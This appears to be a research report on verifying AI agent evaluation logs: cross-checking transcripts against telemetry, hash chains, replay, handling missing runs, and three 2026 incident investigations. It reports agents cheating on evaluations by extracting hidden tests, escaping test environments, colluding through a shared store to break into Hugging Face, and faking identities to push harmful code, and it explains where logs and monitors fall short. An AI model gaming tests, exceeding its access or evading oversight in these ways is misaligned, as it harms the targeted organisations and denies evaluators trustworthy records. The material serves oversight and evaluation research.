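An evaluator can test a log by comparing it with a record that the agent cannot change. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent logs its emails, an authorisation server logs the permissions that people grant, and a mail gateway logs every delivery with a fingerprint of the attachment.

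For one email, the three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came before the delivery. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no record of a permission covering the email. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, this email disproves the firm's claim. For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so Zhao treats the question as undecidable.

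The comparison has to run in both directions. Starting only from the agent's log would reveal invented emails but not omitted ones.

| Agent's log | Gateway's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An email | A matching delivery | The email went out as recorded |
| An email | No delivery | The agent invented the email, or sending failed |
| No email | A delivery | The agent's log omits the email, or another sender was responsible |
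| An email to one address | A delivery to another | The agent's log is wrong, or the software changed the address |

*Hearsay* reports results for checks in both directions. In held-out tests, a search for items that the scaffold had sent or received but not recorded caught 43 of 44 omissions. The reverse check caught 38 of 43 entries for items that the scaffold had never sent, and all 28 entries that it had rewritten.

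These checks work only for actions that reach the outside record. The mail gateway will not log a message that the agent sends through a private webmail account.

The outside record also needs its own source of information. If the scaffold sends its log to a second server, the copy will contain any false entries in the original, though it can still help show whether someone changed the log later.

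### What a hash chain can prove

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a different fingerprint, and with a secure function it is not feasible to find another text with the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that uses the SHA-256 function to link each entry to the one before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the content of entry n, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch or missing entry number.

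Suppose entry 41 records a failed test and somebody changes it to a pass. The content no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash as well, it no longer matches the copy in entry 42. To hide the change, they must recalculate every hash from entry 41 onwards.

Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute the hashes that follow it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. An administrator could also delete the most recent entries, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. The remedy is to give the latest hash and the number of entries to an outside party at regular intervals. An administrator who then changes an older entry can no longer reproduce the hash that the outside party holds. Entries made since the last handover remain unprotected, so with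 hourly handovers, up to an hour of entries can still be rewritten.

*Auditable Agents* ranks log protection on four levels: none, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. A signature lets outsiders verify an entry without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches in its survey had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

None of these methods tests whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a scaffold records an exit code of 0 for a script that returned 1, the false entry receives a valid hash and the chain preserves the error. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore claims only that its system can show that a record existed in a particular form by a certain time and has not changed undetected since.

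A hash chain cannot reveal events that never entered the log, because they receive no sequence number and so leave no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, lists completeness as a non-goal.

Hash chains are still useful in an investigation. If an outside party received the latest hash before anyone knew something had gone wrong, the people under investigation cannot change the earlier entries to fit a later explanation. An investigator can compare those entries with telemetry to check whether they were true.

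### Replaying the recorded calls

Replay tests a record by running its tool calls again. One strict standard for coding agents has two criteria:

- **Edits:** Starting from the project as it was before the session, the recorded edits produce exactly the files that later entered its version history.
- **Commands:** Every recorded shell command, run again in the same folder, prints exactly the same output, byte for byte.

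A record that meets both criteria accounts for the resulting code. A record with invented output will often fail at least one, but a forger who ran the commands before writing the record could meet both.

Two runs can produce the same output but have different effects. The build script in the running example could print the same messages whether or not its background process changes the configuration file. MedAgentBench's tools could also pass a comparison of outputs, because they would return the same false confirmation again.

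An accurate record, however, can easily fail to match a second run. Many test programs print the date or how long the tests took. A command that downloads a package may receive a newer version or fail because the server is offline. Programs that use random numbers may give different results, and tests that run in parallel may finish in a different order. Evaluators can reduce these differences by fixing the clock and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random values) and by supplying stored copies of network replies. They can also accept small differences, but someone has to decide which differences matter.

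Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, leave that decision to a language model. They wanted to turn real coding sessions into benchmark tasks, but had only the recorded sessions, without copies of the users' computers. Their agents therefore reconstruct the starting conditions:

1. **Files.** The agents restore file contents that appear in the trace, infer missing parts from the context and download public data.
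2. **Software.** If the session used a package before any recorded installation, the agents include it in the starting environment. If the original agent installed it midway, they leave it out until that step.
3. **Replay.** A program repeats the tool calls in order. A model compares each new result with the recorded one and gives a score from 0 to 1.
4. **Repair.** The agents correct the files or software behind low scores and replay the session again, typically for up to three rounds. People then check the result.

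The replay score is the average over the scored calls:

replay score = (1/N) × Σ mₜ

N is the number of scored calls and mₜ is the score for call t. Shi and colleagues tried the method on 143 sessions and obtained scores for 132. Most of the other 11 needed hardware or platforms that the system did not support. The average score was 0.9175, and 119 sessions scored at least 0.8. Where scores were available from both before and after the repairs, the average had risen from 0.8192.

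The repairs did not help every session. In a smaller comparison, Shi and colleagues tested the full method against a simpler one that only fixed problems with starting the environment. With the full method, the average was higher for the hardest sessions (0.82, up from 0.53) but lower for the easiest (0.93, down from 0.99).

These scores measure how closely the rebuilt environment matches the record. They are weak evidence that the record was true, because the agents adjust the environment until its results agree with the recorded ones. If a trace contained a false tool result, the agents might build an environment that reproduces it. The average can also hide an important failure. In a session with 40 calls, one complete mismatch lowers an otherwise perfect score only to 0.975, even if that call deleted a database.

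Replay is stronger evidence when the evaluator still has the original environment. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used replay to find out why an agent had failed. The agents in the study wrote Python code to inspect items with hidden weights and values, then chose a valuable set within a weight limit. One agent had learned the task with variables that persisted between turns. With a limit of 25 tool calls per turn, it achieved 66% of the best possible value when its variables persisted and 7% when the system erased them after each turn.

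May and colleagues reran the recorded code in fresh environments, without a model, and reproduced the benchmark's scores. They also logged every inspection. The failing agent averaged 681 inspections per episode but saw only about 26 different items. Those items included a selection worth 71% of the best possible value, but the agent obtained only 9% of that selection's value. Most of the loss therefore came from how the agent used the information, although it also wasted many calls collecting the same information again.

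### Letting the model continue from a recorded step

Replay repeats the agent's recorded choices, so it cannot show what the agent would have done in other conditions. May and colleagues faced this limit when they planned to make a tool return less information per call in another task, where agents explore a network of locations. They used the recorded code to estimate how many more calls the agents would need. They describe the estimate as a design calculation, not evidence, because an agent with the changed tool would write different code. To measure the effect, they had to let the agents attempt the tasks again.

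An evaluator can also let the model continue from the middle of a recorded run. In the running example, this can test whether reading the build script would change what the agent does. The evaluator restores the sandbox to its state just before the build command, from a snapshot or by replaying the earlier calls, then gives the model the original instructions and the recorded conversation up to that point. In half of the runs, the evaluator also includes the script's text.

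The evaluator needs many runs of each kind, because even averages vary between repetitions. When May and colleagues repeated one condition on 16 tasks with the same setup, the average score changed by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval for that difference was −0.02 to 0.26.

A continuation inherits the defects of the record. The restarted model has different information from the original agent if the transcript contains a summary where the agent had the full text, or if the provider withholds earlier reasoning text that the agent could use. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model.

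In the example, even a perfect restoration shows only how the agent responds if it receives the script just before the build command. An agent that had read the script at the start might have taken a different route and never reached that command. To test that, the evaluator has to rerun the task from the beginning.

The benchmark in *Trace2Eval* gives new agents the original request and the reconstructed starting files. Its results therefore show how those agents handle the request from the beginning, not how the original agent would have continued from a later step.

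### Scoring the same runs from both kinds of record

The most direct way to compare transcripts with telemetry is to score the same runs from each and count how often the scores agree. No agreement figure seems to be available for ordinary agent runs, but three studies come close to providing one.

Setia and colleagues compared transcripts with end states, not with a stream of events. Their two judges gave the same answer on 84 of the 127 confirmed harms, or 66%.

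King and colleagues report how accurately detectors recognised attacks from each source, but not how often the two sources agreed. Their detectors also use the evidence differently from a judge that reads a transcript. One uses 86 numerical features, including one that is high when a session both writes and deletes many files, so it may reach the same verdict as a transcript judge for a different reason.

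*Hearsay* describes an experiment in which researchers used a small program to tell the agent that a failed test had passed, and the same false result went into the transcript. They also recorded the sandbox's system calls with the Linux tool strace. A check based on that log flagged all 11 runs in which the false result appeared and none of the 14 control runs. The experiment shows that telemetry can expose a false tool result that also deceives the agent, but it does not measure how often transcripts contain one.

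A future comparison should report how many runs each method flagged and how many both flagged, because overall agreement is misleading for rare behaviour. If each method flags 20 of 1,000 runs but none of the same ones, they still agree on 96% of runs.

The overlap can also help estimate how many cases both methods missed. In Setia and colleagues' study, the state judge caught 99 harms and the transcript judge caught 76, including 66 that the state judge also caught. If the two judges' misses were independent, the total number of harms would be about 99 × 76/66, or 114. Together the judges caught 109, so they would have missed about 5. They actually missed 18 of the confirmed harms, which suggests that harms hard to detect from one kind of record were often hard to detect from the other.

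## Missing and incomplete records

Evaluators can compare two records of a run only if both exist. A gap may cover a whole run, part of a run, or a kind of information that no recorder captured in any run. Losing 1% of events hardly changes a success rate, but the lost events could include the agent's only forbidden write.

### Lost runs

Runs can be lost when the harness fails. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, if one run hits an error, such as a broken sandbox, Inspect by default stops the whole evaluation, keeping the completed runs and leaving the rest unfinished. If the evaluation process dies, for example from a lack of memory or a power cut, the log also lacks any completed runs that Inspect had not yet written to the file. According to UK AISI's *Options*, Inspect usually holds 10 samples (its term for individual test items) before writing, but 100 when it saves one of its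 log formats to remote storage.

Inspect also keeps the unwritten data in a temporary database, so an evaluator can usually rebuild the log, but only for three days after the process ends. The rebuilt log includes runs that were still in progress, up to the crash. Inspect marks these as cancelled, and a later retry starts them again. If a run hangs every time, this can repeat indefinitely unless evaluators have Inspect record such runs as errors. They can also limit how many runs it records this way, so that an outage at a model provider doesn't leave most of an evaluation marked as errors and never rerun.

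Some tools can omit failed runs from the log. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a setting that skips logging for runs with errors so that the evaluator can identify the missing examples and rerun them. If the evaluator forgets to rerun them, the log will contain no runs that failed with an error. The evaluator can discover the gap only by comparing the log with the list of tasks.

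A damaged log can also look like an empty one. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect lists a fix for truncated logs, which used to read as empty and now produce an error message. Another fix concerns errors that arose while Inspect was handling an earlier error. In those cases, the log lost the earlier error, which might have explained why the run failed.

### Lost parts of a run

A run that reaches its limit on time, tokens or messages ends early, so even a complete transcript of it covers only part of the attempt. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes a limit on "working time", which excludes periods when a run is waiting, such as for a busy model. A run can therefore last much longer than its limit, and background programs in the sandbox can continue while it waits. UK AISI advises evaluators to limit clock time as well.

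By default, Inspect removes the sandbox after the task, so the altered configuration file in the running example would disappear too. An evaluator who thought of a new end-state check a week later could not run it unless the harness had saved a copy.

Restarting a failed run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress, creates a gap that is harder to notice. UK AISI warns that Inspect's checkpoints do not save the memory of running processes, tools that are still working, or side effects outside the run. Suppose the container in the running example failed just after the build command, and Inspect resumed from a checkpoint saved at that moment. The transcript would still list the build command, but the background process would be gone, and the configuration file might never change.

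Scaffolds often shorten long tool outputs to save space in the model's context. Inspect's default maximum is 16,384 bytes. Pydantic, which makes a framework for building agents, lets developers keep the start of the output, the end, or both. The default is to keep both and cut the middle. Pydantic recommends keeping the end of build and test output, because errors usually appear there. If the only sign of a failing test is in the middle of a long printout, the default could remove it.

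When a log shortens a piece of text and leaves out a failing test, the evaluator needs to know which version the model received. If the model also received the shortened version, the transcript accurately shows what the agent knew, and the agent can hardly be blamed for missing the failure. If the model received the full text, a judge may wrongly conclude that the agent never saw the failure. Evaluators face the same uncertainty when a scaffold replaces old messages with a summary, or keeps a sub-agent's conclusions but not its transcript.

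Telemetry can take up so much space that some recorders keep only a random sample. Suppose a recorder keeps 10% of its data. If it selects whole runs, one run in ten has a full record. If it selects each event separately, the chance of keeping all three events in a chain, such as the start of the build script, the start of the background process and the write to the file, is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. With either method, an evaluator can estimate totals by multiplying by ten, so 12 recorded network connections give an estimate of about 120. But if the recorder is more likely to keep runs with errors, the evaluator has to know how much more likely in order to correct the estimate.

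Evaluators also remove material on purpose. Dubois and colleagues list filtering out personal information as a step in preparing logs. This can make some questions impossible to answer. If every email address becomes "removed", nobody can tell whether the agent wrote to the right customer. Replacing each address with a consistent code, such as "customer 17", hides the address but still lets evaluators check the recipient. Kirgis and colleagues recommend combining anonymisation with gated access, which lets independent evaluators read transcripts that are not public.

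Organisations may also delete records after a set period. For example, a model request's identifier is of little use to an investigator once the provider has deleted the request.

### Information that no recorder captured

Some tools run on the model provider's servers. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* explains that agents in Inspect can search the web with tools built into models such as Gemini and Grok. These searches run outside the sandbox, so a recorder inside it can't log which sites the provider visited. The evaluator sees only the details the provider returns, which may not be enough to tell whether the agent looked up a benchmark's answers. Restricting searches to approved websites, which Inspect allows for Grok, makes the missing details less important.

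The provider may also use a different model from the one the evaluator requested. This can happen when a safety filter blocks a request and a fallback model answers it, or when a routing service chooses the model. Inspect can identify the substitute only if the provider reports it.

Reasoning text is missing if the provider withholds it, and incomplete if the provider returns only a summary. Evaluators cannot reconstruct the full reasoning from the rest of the transcript, so they have to arrange access before the runs. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained access to the model's raw reasoning from OpenAI.

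Evaluators' own settings can also create gaps. Inspect has options to leave out sample details or images. Without screenshots, a desktop agent's transcript may show where the agent clicked but not what was on the screen.

Kirgis and colleagues say the harness must not leave out significant parts of the trajectory, though they do not require a flawless evaluation. They also recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision. Without these, an evaluator who doubts a score can't tell whether the agent or the grader made the mistake.

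### Why the cause of a gap matters

Whether evaluators can safely ignore missing runs depends on why the runs are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin worked out conditions for ignoring missing data in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), and statisticians now distinguish three cases:

- The gap is unrelated to the result ("missing completely at random"). For example, a disk fault destroys 50 transcripts at random after the runs have finished. The remaining runs are a smaller but fair sample.
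- Recorded facts explain the gap ("missing at random"). For example, agents run out of memory more often on hard tasks because those tasks involve larger files. Among tasks of the same difficulty, the crashes have nothing to do with whether the agent would have succeeded. The evaluator can correct for the gap because the difficulty of every task is on record, including those with lost runs.
- The gap depends on the result itself ("missing not at random"). For example, an agent that has misunderstood a task starts the same program again and again until the container crashes. The lost runs are mostly ones that would have failed, even compared with other runs of the same difficulty.

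In the last case, ignoring the lost runs makes the agent look better than it is, but ignoring lost runs can also make an agent look worse. For example, an agent might solve a security puzzle by taking over a server and, in doing so, break the connection the harness uses to record its success.

A cause of missing records may be related to the result even when it seems not to be. A power cut, for example, ends the runs in progress, and at any moment a long run is more likely to be in progress than a short one. If the harness works through the tasks from easiest to hardest, a power cut also removes mainly the hard tasks.

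An evaluator cannot tell from the completed runs alone whether runs with certain results are more likely to be missing, because the results of the missing runs are unknown. Error messages may identify why a run was lost, and a partial transcript may show that the agent had already passed the tests or was stuck in a loop. The evaluator can also rerun some of the lost tasks.

### A success rate with 50 runs missing

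Suppose an evaluator starts 200 runs, 100 on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. Only 150 runs are complete, and 90 of those succeeded. If q is the share of the 50 lost runs that would have succeeded, the success rate for all 200 is:

success rate = (90 + 50q) / 200

Every way of handling the lost runs amounts to an assumption about q.

| Method | Success rate | Assumption about the 50 lost runs |
|---|---|---|
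| Drop them | 60% | They would have succeeded as often as the complete runs, so 30 would have been successes |
| Count them as failures | 45% | None would have succeeded |
| Weight by difficulty | About 53% | Within each level of difficulty, they would have succeeded as often as the complete runs, so about 15 would have been successes |
| Report bounds | 45–70% | None |

The weighted figure averages the success rates on easy and hard tasks. Of the 95 complete runs on easy tasks, 76 succeeded (80%). Of the 55 complete runs on hard tasks, 14 succeeded (about 25%). Each level of difficulty makes up half of the evaluation, so the weighted rate is the average of the two, about 53%. Dropping the lost runs gives a higher figure because easy tasks make up 63% of the complete runs but only 50% of the evaluation.

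Weighting is a good choice if difficulty explains the gap. If the hard runs that crashed were also the ones going badly, 53% is still too high.

The bounds need no assumption about the lost runs. The economist Charles Manski is known for developing this approach, which finds the lowest and highest values the missing data allow. The lower bound is the success rate if all 50 lost runs failed, and the upper bound is the rate if they all succeeded. The bounds are much wider for hard tasks (14–59%) than for easy ones (76–81%), so an evaluator with limited time should try to recover the lost runs on hard tasks.

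These bounds allow for the missing results but not for chance. Even if the weighting is right, a new set of runs would give a somewhat different rate. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval around the 53% estimate is roughly 46–60%.

How the evaluator treats lost runs can change which of two agents appears better. Suppose a second agent completes all 200 runs and succeeds in 100, or 50%. The first agent is ahead by 10 percentage points if the evaluator drops its lost runs and behind by 5 if the evaluator counts them as failures. The two agents are equal if q, the success rate among the lost runs, is 20%. That is close to the first agent's 25% success rate on hard tasks, and 45 of its 50 lost runs were on hard tasks, so the evaluator has little reason to rank either agent above the other.

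Rerunning even some of the lost tasks can reduce the uncertainty. If the evaluator picks 20 of the 50 at random, runs them again and gets 4 successes, the estimate of q is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 6–44%. The estimated overall success rate is then 50%, with a range of about 46–56% instead of 45–70%. This range allows for chance in the reruns but not in the original 150 runs. Rerunning works only if the new runs finish.

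### What evaluators do with incomplete runs

An unfinished run may count as a failure or as missing data, depending on the question the evaluator is asking. If an agent is stopped after an hour without fixing a bug, it has failed to fix the bug within an hour, but whether it can fix the bug at all is unknown.

Dubois and colleagues exclude incomplete runs in their example, but say that whether to exclude runs, fill in missing values or continue with incomplete data depends on the goal of the analysis. Exclusion suited their purpose because they wanted to find refusals in transcripts they could read to the end. It is less suitable for a search for dangerous behaviour, because an agent that shuts down the recorder or damages its own container produces an incomplete run. Keeping only complete runs might therefore remove the most serious cases.

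Inspect's rules are meant to separate failures of the model from failures of the measurement. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs. One answer is correct, one is wrong, the scoring program crashes on the third, and a model grader gives an unreadable verdict on the fourth. If the evaluation continues after the crash, Inspect excludes the last two runs and reports an accuracy of 1/2. But an unreadable answer from the agent normally counts as incorrect, because following the required format is part of the task.

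By default, Inspect also leaves out runs that crash while the agent is working, but evaluators can choose to score whatever the agent had finished. If the third run in the example had crashed and its partial work had been scored as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3. Scoring partial work makes sense when a crash is a meaningful outcome, such as when the agent's own action caused it. A scorer that can't handle unfinished work may also fail, leaving the run without a score.

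Inspect scores runs that reach a limit on time, tokens or messages instead of treating them as errors, and UK AISI says the score is nearly always "incorrect". The choice of limit can therefore have a large effect on the success rate, so a report that omits the limit is incomplete. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on several benchmarks, that small improvements in efficiency produced large differences in accuracy when timeouts interrupted runs. They also cite a study of cybersecurity agents by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), in which performance kept rising as the number of tokens grew by orders of magnitude.

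In Inspect, one setting can determine whether a refusal counts as a failure or a missing result. By default, Inspect continues after the model refuses a request and scores whatever the agent produces. Evaluators can instead treat a refusal as an error, which removes the run from the success rate unless they also choose to score errors. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and refuses 20, its success rate is 60% under the default and 75% if refusals are excluded. The 75% figure measures how well the agent does on the tasks it accepts.

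Rerunning runs that crash can bias the results. Inspect retries a run after an error only if the evaluator asks it to. UK AISI warns that if some tasks trigger errors more often than others, an agent gets more attempts at those tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at a task, and half of its unsuccessful attempts end in a crash. With no retries, 50% of runs succeed, 25% fail normally and 25% crash. Retrying each crashed run once raises the success rate to 62.5%, although the agent is no better. UK AISI recommends checking whether the results of retried runs differ from those of other runs.

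Averaging over repeated attempts can hide a missing score. If an agent tries a task twice, succeeds once and has no score for the other attempt, Inspect's default average is 1, and the summary counts one scored task and no unscored ones. The gap is visible only in the results for the individual attempts. An evaluator who wants to find every gap should compare those results with the number of attempts planned.

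### Complete transcripts with missing results

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a result can be missing even when the evaluator knows what the agent did. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the evaluation or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

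The time horizon depends heavily on what happens to the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated creates missing data, because nobody knows whether it could have solved those tasks honestly. Whether a run is discarded may also depend on whether the model could have solved the task. If the model cheats mainly when it can't find a legitimate solution, it would have failed most of the discarded runs, and 71 hours is too high. If it cheats whenever it notices an easy opportunity, it might have solved many of the tasks without cheating.

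Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, so the most useful tasks are those long enough for the model to fail some of the time. The missing data helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Counting every cheat as a failure gives a low estimate and counting every cheat as a success gives a high one, much like the 45% and 70% in the worked example. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR's standard rule, which counts cheats as failures, works for measuring how well the model completes tasks within the rules. The resulting 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate of what the model can do, because it assumes that the model would have failed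 every task it cheated on if it had not cheated.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. Removing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks could supply some of the missing results. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat.

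### Estimating coverage from an independent record

To estimate how much a log leaves out, an evaluator can check it against a record from another source. For a transcript and telemetry, the method has four steps:

1. Decide which events the transcript should contain, such as every file that the agent's commands changed.
2. Draw a random sample of those events from the telemetry.
3. Look for each event in the transcript, using a matching rule written in advance. The rule might require the same run and file, with times no more than two seconds apart.
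4. Divide the number of events found by the number in the sample.

The sample has to come from the independent record, because events drawn from the transcript cannot reveal omissions.

Suppose the evaluator samples 200 file changes and finds 184 in the transcripts. The estimated overall coverage is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 87–95%, but coverage may differ greatly between types of event. If 180 of the changes came directly from the agent's tools and the transcripts contain 178 of them, coverage for those is 99%. The other 20 came from programs that scripts had started, and the transcripts contain only 6 of them, or 30%. An evaluator who is worried about what agents do inside scripts should use the 30% figure and sample more of those events, because the 95% interval for 6 out of 20 is about 12–54%.

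The intervals are valid only if events go missing independently, but events in the same run often go missing together. If a harness loses the second half of a transcript, it may lose hundreds of events at once. Sampling one event from each of 200 runs therefore gives more information about coverage than sampling 20 events from each of 10 runs. If the runs differ in length, the evaluator should give events from longer runs more weight.

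Events missing from both records can't enter the sample, so the estimate is too high if the records tend to fail together. For instance, if the scaffold and the telemetry recorder run in the same container, a crash may stop both. An evaluator can reduce this problem by running the recorder on another machine.

It is usually easier to check whether whole runs are missing, because the evaluator can compare the log with the list of runs the harness was supposed to start. There may be no such list for agents in everyday use, so the evaluator has to estimate how much of their activity reaches the monitor. According to CNA, METR estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI's system was set up to monitor only about 75–94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong.

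### What evaluators should disclose

Evaluators should give readers enough information to repeat the calculation with different assumptions. At a minimum, that includes:

- how many runs the evaluator planned, started, completed and scored, for each agent and type of task
- why runs are missing, and how many are missing for each reason
- how the evaluator treated incomplete runs, and whether the rule was in place before the results were known
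- the limits on time, tokens and tool output, and the number of retries
- whether the transcripts contain full reasoning, a summary or none, and which tools ran on a provider's servers
- what the evaluator or the developer removed from the records, and whether it could affect the conclusions
- the main result under at least one other reasonable treatment of the missing runs.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol reports results for three ways of treating the runs in which the model cheated. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It says the informal understanding was that the review was for confidentiality, and that it did not change its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Both the approval requirement and this right are relevant to judging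 how independent the evaluation was.

A short statement about redactions helps readers judge whether a report omits important facts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside four developers, gives the exact dates of its assessment and states that, except where noted, METR redacted no information from the companies that was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this.

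For the worked example, the disclosure could be as short as this: "We planned 200 runs and completed 150. Memory failures ended 5 of the 100 easy runs and 45 of the 100 hard runs. The success rate was 60% among completed runs and 53% after weighting by difficulty. The rate for all 200 runs could be from 45% to 70%, depending on the results of the lost runs."

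## Three investigations of 2026 compared

In July and August 2026, investigators studied three cases in which AI agents acted against real organisations during security tests. In each test, the agent had to gain access to a simulated computer system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared system. About 700 took part in the break-in. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the records.

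Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which UK AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented identities to win over its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

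### What raised the alarm

| Case | Start of the activity | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluations | April, for the earliest incident | A search of stored transcripts on 23 and 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| UK AISI's evaluation | 25 July | Network monitoring on 28 July | About three days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face's security telemetry | Two to three days until the company cut off access |

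On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system by an unusual route. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the harmful code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. That hour does not include any time the agents were active before the alert.

The monitoring covered UK AISI's research systems in general and was not specific to that evaluation. The alert was triggered by the route the data took, not by the attempt to deceive people. Since the agents were allowed to use the internet, an agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it. The alert led staff to one run, and they found the other nine by reviewing all 122.

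While the agent was still at work, a member of the public also noticed the code and warned that it was malicious, according to a timeline from UK AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent was using an invented identity, so readers of the warning had no obvious way to connect it to UK AISI.

Nothing had raised an alarm at Anthropic when it began investigating on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In one incident, a public software registry's security system had automatically removed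 harmful software that the agent released, but Anthropic learned of the release only when it searched the transcripts.

The delay of 12 to 16 weeks therefore reflects how long nobody searched for this behaviour, and isn't evidence that transcript searches are slow. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

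Hugging Face noticed the break-in through its own telemetry, but OpenAI had an earlier warning. On 4 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, agents used an internal software store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused several evaluations and dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access to the store. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, and on 7 July it let experiments restart. By the evening of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages through the new copy.

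Switching to a fresh copy also erased the messages in the old store. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch and none of the earlier messages. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

### Which runs the investigators read

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of these runs, or about 1 in 23,500, led to unauthorised access. This count is a minimum, because Anthropic does not say whether it searched with keywords, a judge or both, how many runs people read, or how it checked for runs the search missed.

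A later search by Anthropic found another incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January, and that Anthropic did not discover this until August. The January run may have been outside the original selection, which would mean Anthropic had defined the set of risky runs too narrowly. Alternatively, the first search may have missed it, in which case other incidents could remain among the 141,006 runs.

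UK AISI avoided the selection problem, at least for this evaluation, by reviewing every run. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the 122 transcripts contained more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. Staff combined automated scanning with expert reading. They have also begun scanning about 40,000 runs from past evaluations, because the same behaviour may have gone unnoticed there.

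For the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues needed transcripts from the relevant agents among tens of thousands. OpenAI first provided about 285, found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from those OpenAI had copied from the agents' shared store, and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one.

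Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the break-in, and the investigators traced only 3 to their writers. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced 6. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the break-in. It traced 25% of them and, allowing for some misses, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

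A search for signs of a break-in tends to find agents that carried out recognisable steps and is more likely to miss agents that mostly planned, asked questions or helped others. For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the text agents used to mark their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier set overlapped with this one, and together they gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

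They then repeated the test with 100 messages from the same week. In 93 cases, an AI analyst found the exact action that had written the message. In 6 others, it found the author but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's container was reset. It could not find the author of the remaining message.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. The 95% interval around 93 in 100 is about 86–97%, so the transcripts could contain somewhat less than 90% of the activity.

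These figures apply only to the main message board. Agents also left messages elsewhere in the shared store and passed files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication in the store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not investigate it carefully.

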